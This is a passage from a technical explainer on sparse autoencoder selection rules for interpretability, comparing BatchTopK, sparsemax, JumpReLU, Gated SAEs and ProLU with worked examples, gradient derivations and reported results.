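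BatchTopK leaves token B with no active latents, so the SAE reconstructs it as the decoder's bias vector. Token B's values are small, so this poor reconstruction adds little to the total error. If each token's error is divided by its squared length, the average over the three tokens rises from 10% under TopK to 34% under BatchTopK. BatchTopK favors tokens with large activations, whether or not they contain more information.

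Rescaling the activations reduces this problem. Scaling all three tokens to length 1 makes their largest values 0.68, 0.95 and 0.91, and BatchTopK then gives three latents to A, one to B and two to C. The total error is 0.20, compared with 0.30 for TopK. Ayonrinde (2024) trained on activations rescaled this way in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*. His Mutual Choice SAE, developed at the same time as BatchTopK, uses essentially the same selection rule.

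In this example, a penalty on L0 could make the same selection as BatchTopK. Under a penalty of λ per active latent, a latent stays on if its squared value exceeds λ, so any λ between 2.25 and 4 would select the same six values. No single λ would reproduce TopK's selection, because token A needs a λ between 9 and 16 and token B needs one between 0.09 and 0.16. *Priors in Time* (2025) makes the general point that TopK corresponds to a separate penalty coefficient for each token, and BatchTopK to one coefficient for the whole batch, set so that an average of k latents are active per token.

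### How much the counts vary on real text

Bussmann and colleagues counted the active latents on each token for one trained SAE. Some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The beginning-of-sequence token, a marker placed before every stretch of text, produced a separate peak at the low end of the distribution.

Nothing comes before this marker, so the language model's activation there is always the same, and one latent should be enough to reconstruct it. A TopK SAE with k = 32 still uses 32. Ayonrinde found the same low peak in his own SAE at about 10 latents, which is far fewer than 32 but still well above the one that should be enough.

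The marker illustrates BatchTopK's advantage but explains little of it. Bussmann and colleagues used sequences of up to 128 tokens. With k = 32, reducing the marker's active latents from 32 to 1 frees 31 for the rest of the sequence, which is about a quarter of a latent for each of the other 127 tokens in a full-length sequence. Most of the benefit must come from the wide variation in how many latents ordinary tokens use.

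The spread may not follow the complexity of the text. Stępień and colleagues call the variation largely incidental, because several high values on a token may reflect redundant latents or noise instead of several distinct concepts. BatchTopK does not estimate how many latents a token needs. It only compares the sizes of activations, which do not always match the token's complexity, as the token B example shows. Stępień and colleagues' own SoftSAE does learn to predict how many latents to use, but it did not reconstruct better in the Gemma 2 2B comparison described earlier. BatchTopK explained 85.7% of the variance with an average of 38.3 latents, about one percentage point more than SoftSAE. The variation therefore seems at least as useful for reconstruction as a learned prediction. Bussmann and colleagues did not test interpretability directly, so their results do not show whether the variation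 makes an individual token's code easier to understand.

### Dependence on the rest of the batch

Under TopK, a token's code depends only on the token and the SAE's weights, but under BatchTopK it also depends on the other tokens in the batch. Suppose that a weak token D, with values 1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, replaces token A in the example. The six largest values are now 6, 2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.9 and 0.4. Token B now has two active latents instead of none, although its own activation has not changed.

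Dependence on the batch mostly adds noise during training, because researchers shuffle activations from many texts and each large batch contains a similar mix of strong and weak tokens. It is more of a problem after training, when someone studying a single document would get different codes depending on how they divided it into batches. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the ranking at that stage with a fixed threshold estimated from multiple batches.

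Batch size determines how much the other tokens in a batch affect which of a token's values are kept. With one token per batch, BatchTopK is identical to TopK. As the batch grows, the cut-off (the smallest value kept) varies less from batch to batch, and BatchTopK comes close to applying a single constant threshold to every token. Bussmann and colleagues used 4,096 tokens per batch, so with k = 32 and 12,288 latents, BatchTopK keeps about 131,000 values out of 50 million. They listed the effect of batch size among the open questions, and a much smaller batch could behave noticeably differently.

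They also suggested a way to make the cut-off steadier. Keeping 32 of every 12,288 values means keeping the top 0.26%, so the cut-off in each batch estimates the 99.74th percentile of all pre-activations. Training could maintain a running average of this percentile over many batches and keep every value above it. The count in any one batch would then vary slightly around n × k, but a token's code would depend much less on the other tokens in its batch. They proposed this as future work and reported no experiment.

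The noise may be beneficial because the SAE learns to reconstruct the same token with different numbers of active latents in different batches. Ayonrinde reports that reconstructions from his Mutual Choice SAEs remained useful over a wider range of k than those from TopK SAEs.

### One cut-off for every latent

BatchTopK compares values across latents as well as across tokens, so the same cut-off applies to every latent in a batch. Keeping the largest values makes sense for lowering squared error when decoder directions have length 1, but it makes less sense for detecting whether a feature is present.

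Suppose the cut-off is 0.8. One latent tracks a feature that is faint in the model's activations, and its pre-activation is about 0.5 when the feature is present and near zero otherwise. Another tracks a strong feature, and its pre-activation is about 5 when the feature is present and up to 1 when it is absent. The shared cut-off misses the faint feature every time and lets through some false positives for the strong one. A threshold of 0.3 for the first latent and 2 for the second would avoid both errors. Ayonrinde lists comparing latents with different natural scales as a limitation of his own method, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that it is especially harmful at high L0.

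Training has no direct way to correct the problem, because no gradient adjusts the cut-off. The cut-off is the smallest value that the ranking keeps, so it moves only when the pre-activations change. As with TopK, the faint feature's latent gets no gradient from the main reconstruction while it is off, and AuxK helps only once the latent counts as dead. Ayonrinde therefore extends AuxK to latents that are still alive but seldom active. He takes the least active quarter of the dictionary and applies the extra loss to latents that are active less than 60% as often as their rank would predict.

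*Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a related risk called an activation lottery, in which a latent that is rarely active but reaches very large values can displace latents with moderate values on many tokens. The paper's Sampled-SAE first scores each latent based on its pre-activations over the whole batch, then applies BatchTopK to only the k × ℓ latents with the highest scores. When ℓ is large enough to include the whole dictionary, this is ordinary BatchTopK.

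They tested this on one layer of Pythia-160M, with 25 million training tokens. BatchTopK had the lowest reconstruction error. With ℓ between 3 and 5, the best versions of Sampled-SAE did better than BatchTopK at sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can identify a known concept. These versions also had less feature absorption, in which a latent for a general concept fails to activate on cases that a more specific latent covers. They had two to three times as many latents that were active on more than 10% of tokens.

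These gains are weak evidence for the lottery explanation. Frequently active latents become more common partly because of arithmetic. If n × k active values have to fit into k × ℓ latents, the average admitted latent is active on a fraction 1/ℓ of the batch, or 20% when ℓ = 5. The scores that worked best also did a poor job of filtering out rare, large values, because they measure the length of the vector of a latent's values over the batch, or the square of that length. Oozeer and colleagues say that this favors a latent with a value of 10 on half the tokens over one with a value of 100 on 5% of them, but the second vector is about three times as long and so scores higher. They also tested the idea directly on synthetic data they built with rare, strong features. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, but Sampled-SAE trained so poorly that they could not yet compare which features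 each method had found.

Ayonrinde's second method, Feature Choice, keeps each latent's m largest values across the batch. It never compares different latents, so those with naturally small values are not at a disadvantage. Giving every latent the same m worked badly because some features are much more common than others. Ayonrinde therefore lets m fall with a latent's rank, roughly in proportion to 1/(rank + 6.8) for GPT-2 small, which resembles how word frequencies fall in English. This recovered over 10% more of the language model's loss than a uniform m. He reports no dead latents, but this follows almost directly from the rule, which forces each latent to be active at regular intervals whether or not it is useful.

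### Sparsemax: a cut-off for each input

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, remove k altogether and compute a separate cut-off for each input. Their encoder gives every latent a score z_i that measures how well it matches the input. A function called sparsemax then turns the scores into latent values:

f_i = max(z_i − τ, 0), with τ chosen so that f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M = 1

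To find τ, the method sorts the scores from largest to smallest. It then finds the largest r for which the r-th score is above (sum of the top r scores − 1)/r. At that r, the expression equals τ, and r is the number of active latents. Three sets of scores show how r varies.

| Scores | τ | Latent values | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 4 |
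| 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |

When one latent matches the input much better than the rest, only that latent is active, and when several match about equally well, they share the total. The input's code no longer depends on a batch. Gradients can flow through τ because it is a function of the scores. All latents still share one cut-off on each input.

Wang and colleagues describe the number of active latents as following the complexity of the input, but it also depends on the scale of the scores, which training determines. The scores in the third row of the table are ten times those in the second, and the number of active latents falls from four to one because sparsemax responds to the absolute gaps between scores. There is no k to set, so a researcher gets whatever average L0 the training produces.

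The latent values also differ here because they always sum to 1. The reconstruction is therefore a weighted average of the decoder directions and cannot grow in proportion to the input. Subtracting τ also lowers every active value, although longer decoder directions can make up for that.

*Projecting Assumptions* had already used sparsemax in an SAE called SpaDE, which scores each latent by the distance between the input and a learned reference point. On the synthetic data where a fixed k had failed, the number of latents SpaDE activated for each concept almost matched the concept's dimension under one choice of settings. Wang and colleagues replace the distances with a form of attention, which language models use to combine information from different tokens. In their SAE, each latent has one underlying vector, which two learned matrices turn into the latent's encoder and decoder directions.

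*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* reports the normalized MSE on web text of SAEs trained on GPT-2 small at four dictionary sizes, with k = 32 for TopK and BatchTopK.

| Latents | TopK | BatchTopK | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.005 |
| 6,144 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| 12,288 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.004 |
| 24,576 | 0.055 | 0.060 | 0.039 |

Sparsemax has the lowest error in every row, but Wang and colleagues do not match its L0 to the 32 latents the other methods use, so it may simply be using more latents. Doubling the dictionary from 3,072 to 6,144 latents also raises the error at least fourfold for all three methods, when a larger dictionary should lower it, so something other than the selection rule is evidently affecting these runs.

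In the more informative image experiments, Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each class of image, they kept only the latents that were active most often on that class and measured how well CLIP could still classify the reconstructed images. Most of the improvement in accuracy came from sparsemax. On ImageNet with 10 latents per class, an ordinary ReLU SAE reached 22.2% accuracy, compared with 24.1% after adding only the attention structure, 39.7% after adding only sparsemax, and 42.1% after adding both.

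On ImageNet, the sparsemax SAE used an average of 24 latents per input, so Wang and colleagues retrained TopK and BatchTopK with k = 24, which makes the comparison fairer. They report this comparison for Food101, a collection of food photographs. With 10 latents per class, BatchTopK reached 49.5% and sparsemax 59.2%. With 50 per class, the two were almost equal, at 69.4% and 69.5%. With all latents, BatchTopK reached 75.6% and sparsemax 80.0%. Sparsemax seems to concentrate the information about a class in fewer latents, at least for these images.

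Wang and colleagues also propose using the sparsemax average to choose k for other methods. On Food101, BatchTopK did slightly better with k = 24 than with k = 32 at every number of latents per class, while TopK did better in three of five cases and worse in the other two. The test compared only two values of k on one image collection, so it shows that 24 was usually better than 32, but not that 24 is the best choice.

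## JumpReLU: a learned threshold for each latent

A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent during training. A latent is active on a token when its pre-activation exceeds its threshold, so selecting the active latents requires no ranking and does not depend on the rest of the batch. Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in 2024.

The activation function is

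JumpReLU_θ(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

where θ is positive. The name is older than its use in SAEs. Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, put the function into finished image classifiers to make them harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image. They used a single threshold for the whole network and chose its value by testing, without retraining anything. In an SAE, the thresholds are trainable parameters, and most of the difficulty lies in finding a gradient for them.

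### A price for each active latent

The loss is the squared error plus a penalty on L0:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ L0

L0 = H(π₁ − θ₁) + H(π₂ − θ₂) + … + H(π_M − θ_M)

Here H is the step function, which equals 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise, so the sum counts the active latents.

JumpReLU therefore still has a sparsity coefficient, λ, and as with L1, a researcher can't tell from its value what the final L0 will be. But this λ scales a penalty on the number of active latents, so it doesn't shrink their values.

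λ also has a concrete meaning. It is the reduction in squared error that justifies switching on one more latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescale the activations so that their average squared length is 1. At λ = 0.001, a latent is then worth activating on a token if it removes an error of at least 0.1% of that average. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active latents, and the price this implies depends on the data. JumpReLU fixes the price, and the number depends on the data.

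### Why a single token gives no gradient

Suppose a latent has a threshold θ of 0.5 and a pre-activation of 0.55 on some token. Raising the threshold to 0.51 or 0.54 changes nothing, because the latent stays on with a value of 0.55. When the threshold reaches 0.55, the latent switches off and the loss jumps. The loss on one token is therefore flat in θ except at that jump, so its derivative is zero everywhere else and gradient descent never moves the threshold. Averaging over a batch produces more and smaller jumps, but the loss is still flat between them.

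Over all the text the SAE could see, however, the pre-activations form a continuous distribution, so a tiny increase in θ switches the latent off on a correspondingly tiny share of tokens. The expected loss therefore changes smoothly and has a useful derivative, although the loss on any actual batch does not. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, Louizos, Welling and Kingma used a related idea in 2018 to penalize the number of non-zero weights in a network. They made the weights random and took the gradient of the expected loss. In a JumpReLU SAE, the variation between tokens smooths the expected loss, so nothing has to be made random.

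### The gradient of the expected loss

Suppose one latent's threshold rises slightly, from θ to θ + δ, while everything else stays the same. The latent switches off on tokens whose pre-activation lies between the two values, and no other tokens are affected. The affected tokens make up a share p(θ)δ of the total, where p(θ) is the probability density of the latent's pre-activation at θ.

Switching it off saves λ in penalty but removes the latent's contribution, θd, from the reconstruction. If the error vector was e_on while the latent was on, it is now e_on + θd. The squared error therefore rises by

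‖e_on + θd‖² − ‖e_on‖² = 2θ d·e_on + θ²‖d‖².

Call this rise I. It differs between tokens, because the other latents do better on some than on others, so the expected loss depends on its average over the tokens at the threshold. Multiplying the net change by the share of tokens and dividing by δ gives

derivative of the expected loss with respect to θ = (E[I | π = θ] − λ) p(θ).

Rajamanoharan and colleagues write I in a shorter form:

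I = 2θ d·(x − x̂)

The two forms agree if H(0) = ½, so that a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half on. The reconstruction then contains θd/2 instead of θd, and the error is e_on + θd/2. Multiplying this error by 2θd gives the same two terms as before.

The term E[I | π = θ] is the average increase in reconstruction error from dropping the latent on tokens where its pre-activation is at the threshold, and λ is the reduction in the sparsity penalty from dropping it. If the increase in error is larger than λ, the derivative is positive and gradient descent lowers the threshold; if it is smaller, the threshold rises. The density p(θ) measures how many tokens a small change in the threshold would affect. If no tokens have pre-activations near θ, the derivative is zero and the threshold does not change.

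### Where a threshold settles

The formula is easy to check on the isolated latent from the first section. Its decoder direction has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, and its encoder finds the ideal value. At the threshold, that ideal value is θ. A half-on latent supplies θ/2 and leaves an error of θ/2 along d, so

I = 2θ × θ/2 = θ².

The derivative is (θ² − λ) p(θ), which is zero when θ = √λ. The threshold rises when it is below √λ and falls when it is above, so it settles there. A fixed penalty per active latent gave the same cut-off in the first section, and it also appears in classical sparse coding. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* (2023), which applies sparse coding to the brain's primary visual cortex, describes an algorithm for squared error plus an L0 penalty that repeatedly refines the coefficients and sets to zero any whose size is at most the square root of a threshold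 parameter.

If every latent were like this, every threshold would settle at √λ, and a single shared cut-off would do just as well. Thresholds differ because encoders make mistakes. Suppose that on tokens with pre-activation θ, the ideal value averages a instead of θ. The error along d is then a − θ/2, and the average of I is

2θ (a − θ/2) = θ (2a − θ).

When the feature is absent, a is zero and I is −θ². Dropping the latent then improves the reconstruction, so the threshold would rise even if λ were zero.

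The previous section described two latents that BatchTopK's shared cut-off of 0.8 handled badly. One tracks a strong feature, and its pre-activation is about 5 when the feature is present and up to 1 when it is absent. Under JumpReLU, while this latent's threshold is below 1, most tokens with pre-activations near the threshold are false positives, so training keeps raising it. Above 1, the few tokens near the threshold do contain the feature. Dropping one would add more than 1 to the squared error and save only λ = 0.2 in sparsity penalty, so the threshold settles just above 1.

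The other latent tracks a faint feature, with a pre-activation of about 0.5 when the feature is present. Its threshold settles near √0.2, or 0.45, low enough to catch most occurrences. At λ = 0.3, the threshold would move towards 0.55 and the latent would miss most of them. Having a separate threshold means that a faint feature isn't compared with stronger ones, but the latent will still mostly miss it if the penalty for activating the latent exceeds the feature's contribution to the reconstruction.

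### Stand-in derivatives

Training has to estimate the derivative from batches. Rajamanoharan and colleagues do this with a straight-through estimator (STE), which runs the network with its discontinuous function but uses a made-up derivative to compute gradients. Bengio, Léonard and Courville introduced the term in *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) and credited the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton's version computed gradients as if a step function's output equaled its input. Bengio and colleagues noted that the resulting gradient is biased, although it has the right sign when there is only one layer of such units.

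JumpReLU's stand-in derivatives are non-zero only in a narrow window around the threshold. The width of the window is the bandwidth, ε.

derivative of JumpReLU_θ(z) with respect to θ: −θ/ε if z is within ε/2 of θ, and 0 otherwise

derivative of H(z − θ) with respect to θ: −1/ε if z is within ε/2 of θ, and 0 otherwise

The gradient calculation thus treats each jump as a steep ramp of width ε. Raising θ past a pre-activation lowers H by 1 and the latent's value by about θ, and the stand-in derivatives spread these drops evenly over the window.

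The chain rule then gives each token's contribution. The squared error changes at a rate of −2 d·(x − x̂) with the latent's value, and the value changes at a rate of −θ/ε with the threshold. Their product is 2θ d·(x − x̂)/ε, which is I/ε. The penalty contributes −λ/ε. For a batch of N tokens, the average gradient is therefore

(1/(Nε)) × the sum of (I − λ) over the tokens in the window.

If m tokens fall in the window, this equals

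(m/(Nε)) × (average I in the window − λ).

This has the same form as the exact derivative. The average of I over the window estimates E[I | π = θ], and m/(Nε) estimates the density p(θ), since it is the share of tokens in the window divided by the window's width. Statisticians call this method kernel density estimation. The kernel is the function that weights each observation, here a rectangle that counts everything inside the window equally. Using the stand-in derivatives is therefore justified because together they estimate the true gradient of the expected loss.

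The estimate also explains the convention that a latent at its threshold is half on. No token in a real batch sits exactly at the threshold. For the isolated latent, when a token is just above the threshold, the latent is on and there is no error along d, so I is zero. When a token is just below, the latent is off and the error is about θ, so I is about 2θ². If the window contains equal numbers of both, the average is about θ², which matches the exact calculation. The value of I for a single token is therefore weak evidence of whether the threshold is right.

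### A batch of ten tokens

Suppose θ = 0.5, ε = 0.2, λ = 0.25 and the batch has ten tokens. The window runs from 0.4 to 0.6. Eight tokens have pre-activations outside it, so they contribute nothing to the threshold's gradient, no matter how badly the SAE reconstructs them. The other two are as follows.

| Pre-activation | Latent | d·(x − x̂) | I | I − λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | off | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
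| 0.54 | on | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.15 |

Because 2θ is 1 here, I equals d·(x − x̂). The last column adds up to −0.10, and dividing by Nε = 10 × 0.2 = 2 gives a gradient of −0.05. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.505.

The density form gives the same result. Two of the ten tokens fall in a window of width 0.2, so the estimated density is 1. The average I is 0.20, which is 0.05 less than the penalty of 0.25. This suggests that a latent just above its threshold contributes slightly too little to justify its penalty.

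Without the token at 0.54, the gradient would have been 0.05/2, or +0.025, and the threshold would have fallen. With so few tokens in the window, one token can reverse the direction of the update.

### Choosing the bandwidth

A wider window contains more tokens, which makes the estimate less noisy, but it also biases the estimate by including tokens far from the threshold. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report both problems in *Gemma Scope*, for which they trained hundreds of JumpReLU SAEs on Gemma 2. A large ε gave SAEs that were sparse enough but reconstructed less accurately than they could have. When ε was too small, the gradients were so noisy that the thresholds failed to train, and the SAEs were not sparse.

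The isolated latent shows one way in which a wide window can cause too much sparsity. Suppose that its pre-activations are evenly spread over the window. For tokens in the upper half, I is zero. For a token in the lower half with pre-activation z, I is 2θz, and z averages θ − ε/4. Over the whole window, the average of I is

θ² − θε/4

instead of θ². The threshold settles where this equals λ, which is about ε/8 too high. With λ = 0.25 and ε = 0.2, it ends up at about 0.526 instead of 0.5. In real SAEs the spread is uneven and the errors of other latents also matter, so the bias could be larger or even have the opposite sign.

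In practice, the window is very narrow. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use ε = 0.001 and batches of 4,096 tokens. A latent that is active on 1% of tokens has about 41 active values in such a batch. If these were spread evenly over a range of 0.2, one would fall in the window only about once in five batches.

In online comments on the method, Rajamanoharan confirms that hardly any activations fall in the window, even for the latents that fire most often. He had worried that this would make the estimate useless, but he thinks it works because each step moves the threshold only slightly, so the noise averages out over many steps. Larger batches and momentum, which carries part of each update over to the next, should have reduced the noise, but neither helped much. He suspects that one bandwidth for all latents is too narrow for some and too wide for others, but giving each latent its own would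 require a reliable way to adapt it during training.

The shape of the kernel matters little. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues replaced the rectangle with triangular, Gaussian and other standard kernels on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, the reconstruction–sparsity curves barely changed. A better kernel only slightly improves the balance between noise and bias, which makes little difference when the noise is so large.

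Besides noise, the learning rate can also be an obstacle to learning a threshold. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes an adapter that steers a language model through SAE latents, with thresholds trained using an STE. The thresholds became effective only at learning rates about a thousand times higher than the highest rate that worked for the adapter's other weights.

The right bandwidth also depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation becomes ten times as large, so do the pre-activations, and θ and ε have to grow tenfold to have the same effect. λ has to grow a hundredfold, because the reconstruction error is squared and so grows by that much. The size of raw activations can vary by several orders of magnitude between parts of a model, so Lieberum and colleagues divide each dataset by a constant that makes the average squared length 1. After training, they build the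 constant into the SAE's weights so that users can run the SAE on raw activations.

With this rescaling, ε = 0.001 has worked on many models. Lieberum and colleagues used it for every SAE in their collection. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) used it for SAEs trained on medical text, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) kept it for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso set both ε and the starting threshold to 1 for their synthetic data, and Anthropic's team uses ε = 2 with a different scaling of the activations.

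### Keeping the threshold positive

A gradient step could push a small threshold below zero, and JumpReLU would then let negative values through. To prevent this, Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the logarithm of the threshold, t, and compute θ = exp(t), which is always positive. The gradient for t is θ times the gradient for θ. In the batch of ten, the gradient for t would be 0.5 × −0.05 = −0.025. Adding a fixed amount to t multiplies θ by a fixed factor, so the change in θ is proportional to θ.

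All thresholds start at 0.001. The encoder directions start as random unit vectors, so for an activation of length 1 with 3,584 coordinates, a typical pre-activation has a magnitude of about 0.017, well above the threshold. Nearly half of the latents are therefore active at first, about as many as with an ordinary ReLU. Sparsity develops as the thresholds rise and the encoder learns, which can take a long time. λ starts at zero and reaches its full value after 10,000 steps, or about 40 million tokens.

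When a threshold is below ε/2, the window extends below zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues apply a ReLU to the pre-activations before the jump, so that negative values cannot influence the gradient. The ReLU doesn't change the SAE's output, since JumpReLU would have set those values to zero anyway.

Their published pseudo-code does not quite achieve this. The ReLU sets every negative pre-activation to zero, and zero lies inside the window whenever θ is smaller than ε/2. With θ = 0.0004 and ε = 0.001, the window runs from −0.0001 to 0.0009, so every token with a negative pre-activation would count as near the threshold. This is probably harmless, because I is close to zero for such a small θ, so each of these tokens contributes about −λ/ε and pushes the threshold back up. The tokens drop out of the window once θ exceeds 0.0005.

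### What the penalty trains

In this version of the method, the L0 penalty trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights receive gradients from the squared error alone, and only through latents that are on, as in a TopK SAE. In the batch of ten, the token at 0.54 updates the latent's encoder and decoder directions. The token at 0.46 leaves both unchanged but still affects the threshold, unlike in TopK and BatchTopK. When a latent just misses the cut-off on a token, training can lower its threshold if activating the latent there would reduce the squared error.

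The L0 penalty trains only the thresholds, but it could also have trained the encoder. Whether a latent is on depends on π − θ, so lowering the pre-activation π would reduce L0 just as well as raising the threshold θ. Stand-in derivatives for the pre-activations could pass the penalty's gradient to the encoder. Rajamanoharan reports that his team tried this and that it worked less well than training the thresholds alone. Anthropic's team does let these gradients reach all the parameters, in a recipe that also replaces the L0 penalty with a smooth approximation.

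A latent can still die if its threshold rises so far that the whole window around it lies above every pre-activation, because the latent then gets no gradient from either term of the loss. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues found few dead latents in their SAEs on Gemma 2 9B, even without AuxK or any other special measure. They counted a latent as dead if it was active on fewer than one in ten million tokens.

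JumpReLU also keeps each training step simple, because it compares each pre-activation with a threshold and needs neither a sort nor a second reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues held the decoder directions at length 1, but later found that dropping this constraint left the reconstruction–sparsity curves unchanged, as the rescaling argument in the first section suggests.

The stand-in derivatives work for other losses that depend on which latents are active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used them to train towards a chosen L0, and McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on latents that are active on too many tokens.

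### How Gated SAEs differ

The Gated SAE, which the first section introduced, turns out to contain a JumpReLU. Its encoder computes two numbers for each latent. In the usual version, both use the same encoder direction w:

gate = w·x + b_gate

value = r (w·x) + b_mag

where r is a learned positive scaling factor. The latent is on if the gate is positive, and it then outputs the value, or zero if the value is negative. The gate is positive when w·x exceeds −b_gate, which is the same as the value exceeding b_mag − r b_gate. The encoder is therefore equivalent to a JumpReLU applied to the value, with the threshold

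θ = b_mag − r b_gate.

For example, if r = 2, b_gate = −0.4 and b_mag = −0.1, the threshold is −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7. When w·x is 0.5, the gate is 0.1, so the latent is on, and the value is 0.9, which is above the threshold. When w·x is 0.3, the gate is −0.1, so the latent is off, and the value is 0.5, which is below the threshold.

The two methods differ in how they train this encoder. The gate is a step function, so it has the same missing gradient as JumpReLU's threshold. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead train the gate with an L1 penalty on the positive gate numbers and a second loss that measures how well those numbers reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. The extra reconstruction raises the compute for each training update by 50%. The L1 penalty is also larger for a gate number far above zero than for one that is barely positive, although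 both add one latent to the count. JumpReLU trains the threshold on the actual reconstruction and penalizes every active latent equally.

An informal test suggests that the penalty matters as well as the activation function. Rajamanoharan says that when his team trained JumpReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty instead of L0, the reconstruction–sparsity curves got worse and were certainly not much better than those of Gated SAEs. He considers a Gated SAE roughly an approximation of a JumpReLU SAE with an L1 loss. The reverse test, an L0 penalty with an ordinary ReLU, is not possible in this setup because the penalty would have no threshold to train and therefore no effect.

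### How ProLU differs

ProLU is closer still to JumpReLU. Taggart proposed it in *ProLU* a few months earlier, in 2024, with the definition

ProLU(m, b) = m if m + b > 0 and m > 0, and 0 otherwise

where m is the encoder's output before any bias and b is a learned bias. When b is negative, this is a JumpReLU with θ = −b. When b is positive, it is an ordinary ReLU and b has no effect. Both functions closely resemble one called TRec, which Konda, Memisevic and Krueger had used in autoencoders about a decade before.

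Taggart kept the L1 penalty, which still pushes the latents' values down in ProLU SAEs. He also used different stand-in derivatives. In the version he derived from an STE, the derivative with respect to b is m on every token where the latent is on, and zero elsewhere. If θ = 0.5, a token with m = 3 contributes a derivative of 3, although no small change in the threshold could switch the latent off there. A token with m = 0.49 contributes nothing, although a slightly lower threshold would switch the latent on. JumpReLU's stand-ins are zero for the token at 3 and nonzero for the one at 0.49.

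ProLU's gradients therefore do not estimate how the expected loss changes with the threshold. Taggart found them by experiment, worked out a derivation afterwards, and writes that he still feels he is missing part of the explanation. ProLU nonetheless did better than ordinary L1 SAEs in his tests. He raises the possibility that the invented gradients happen to point more towards a low L0, which researchers want, than the true gradient of the L1 loss does. Gao and colleagues later found that ProLU reconstructed less accurately than Gated and TopK SAEs at the same sparsity, and Rajamanoharan and colleagues left it out of their own comparisons for that reason.

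## How hard each method is to tune

A researcher who wants 50 active latents per token can set k to 50 in a TopK or BatchTopK SAE and train it once. With JumpReLU, the researcher has to guess a value of λ, train the SAE, measure its L0 and usually try again. JumpReLU also has settings for estimating the threshold gradient, which the other two methods don't need.

| Method | What determines L0 | Other settings specific to the method |
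|---|---|---|
| TopK | k | weight of the AuxK loss, number of dead latents it uses |
| BatchTopK | k, as an average | the same, plus a batch large enough to keep the cut-off steady |
| JumpReLU | λ and the data | bandwidth, starting threshold, schedule for raising λ |

### Setting k before training

For *Qwen-Scope* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team trained 544 TopK SAEs without having to search for the right coefficient for any of them. The SAEs cover every layer of seven Qwen language models, whose activation vectors have between 2,048 and 5,120 coordinates. Each layer has one SAE with k = 50 and another with k = 100.

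The team also used one AuxK weight, 1/32, and almost all the SAEs ended with a negligible number of dead latents. However, a few activations, mostly at the first token of a sequence in two of the models, were so large that they could have destabilized training, so the team filtered them out.

Choosing k also doesn't guarantee that an SAE will train well at that k. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found more dead latents in BatchTopK SAEs with k = 15 than in those with larger k, even with AuxK. These latents still activated, but very rarely.

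Setting sparsity directly helps most when a particular L0 is needed, for example to compare two dictionary sizes at the same sparsity. It saves less work when plotting a full reconstruction–sparsity curve, because that takes several training runs with any method, and it matters little whether the points fall at L0 values of 47 and 90 or 50 and 100.

### Sweeping λ for JumpReLU

Bussmann and colleagues compared the three methods at L0 values of 16, 32 and 64. They only had to set k for TopK and BatchTopK, but for JumpReLU they had to find coefficients that brought L0 close to each value.

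| Wanted L0 | λ on GPT-2 small | λ on Gemma 2 2B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.004 | 0.02 | 5 |
| 32 | 0.0018 | 0.005 | 2.8 |
| 64 | 0.0008 | 0.001 | 1.25 |

The coefficients for one model are a poor guide to the other. A researcher who used 0.004 on Gemma 2 2B, expecting the L0 of 16 it gives on GPT-2 small, would get about 35, judging by the neighboring values. A fixed conversion factor would not help either, because doubling L0 requires dividing λ by about 2.2 on GPT-2 small but by 4 or 5 on Gemma 2 2B. A difference in activation scale cannot explain why the ratio between the two models' coefficients drops from 5 to 1.25, because it would multiply all three coefficients by roughly the same amount.

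Each of these runs used a billion tokens. When Bussmann and colleagues compared methods across four dictionary sizes at an L0 of 32, they left JumpReLU out because they could not fix its L0. Choosing the nearest SAE from an existing sweep avoids extra runs but gives inexact matches. For their study of human ratings, Rajamanoharan and colleagues used this approach to pick the SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150. Bussmann and colleagues object that this can mean comparing SAEs with quite different sparsity.

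Sweeps affect how researchers store their data when they train a large collection of SAEs. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues swept λ separately for each dictionary size. They saved the language models' activations to disk so that they could retrain SAEs at will. The activations for 8 billion tokens at every layer and site of two Gemma 2 models took up about 17 pebibytes (19 million gigabytes). They estimated that storing this data for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than generating it again. Several runs with different coefficients could then read the same data through shared servers.

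Much of this work went into the released SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues released over 2,000 of them, with about five sparsity levels for each of the more than 400 main combinations, so users can choose a level themselves.

### Whether the default settings transfer

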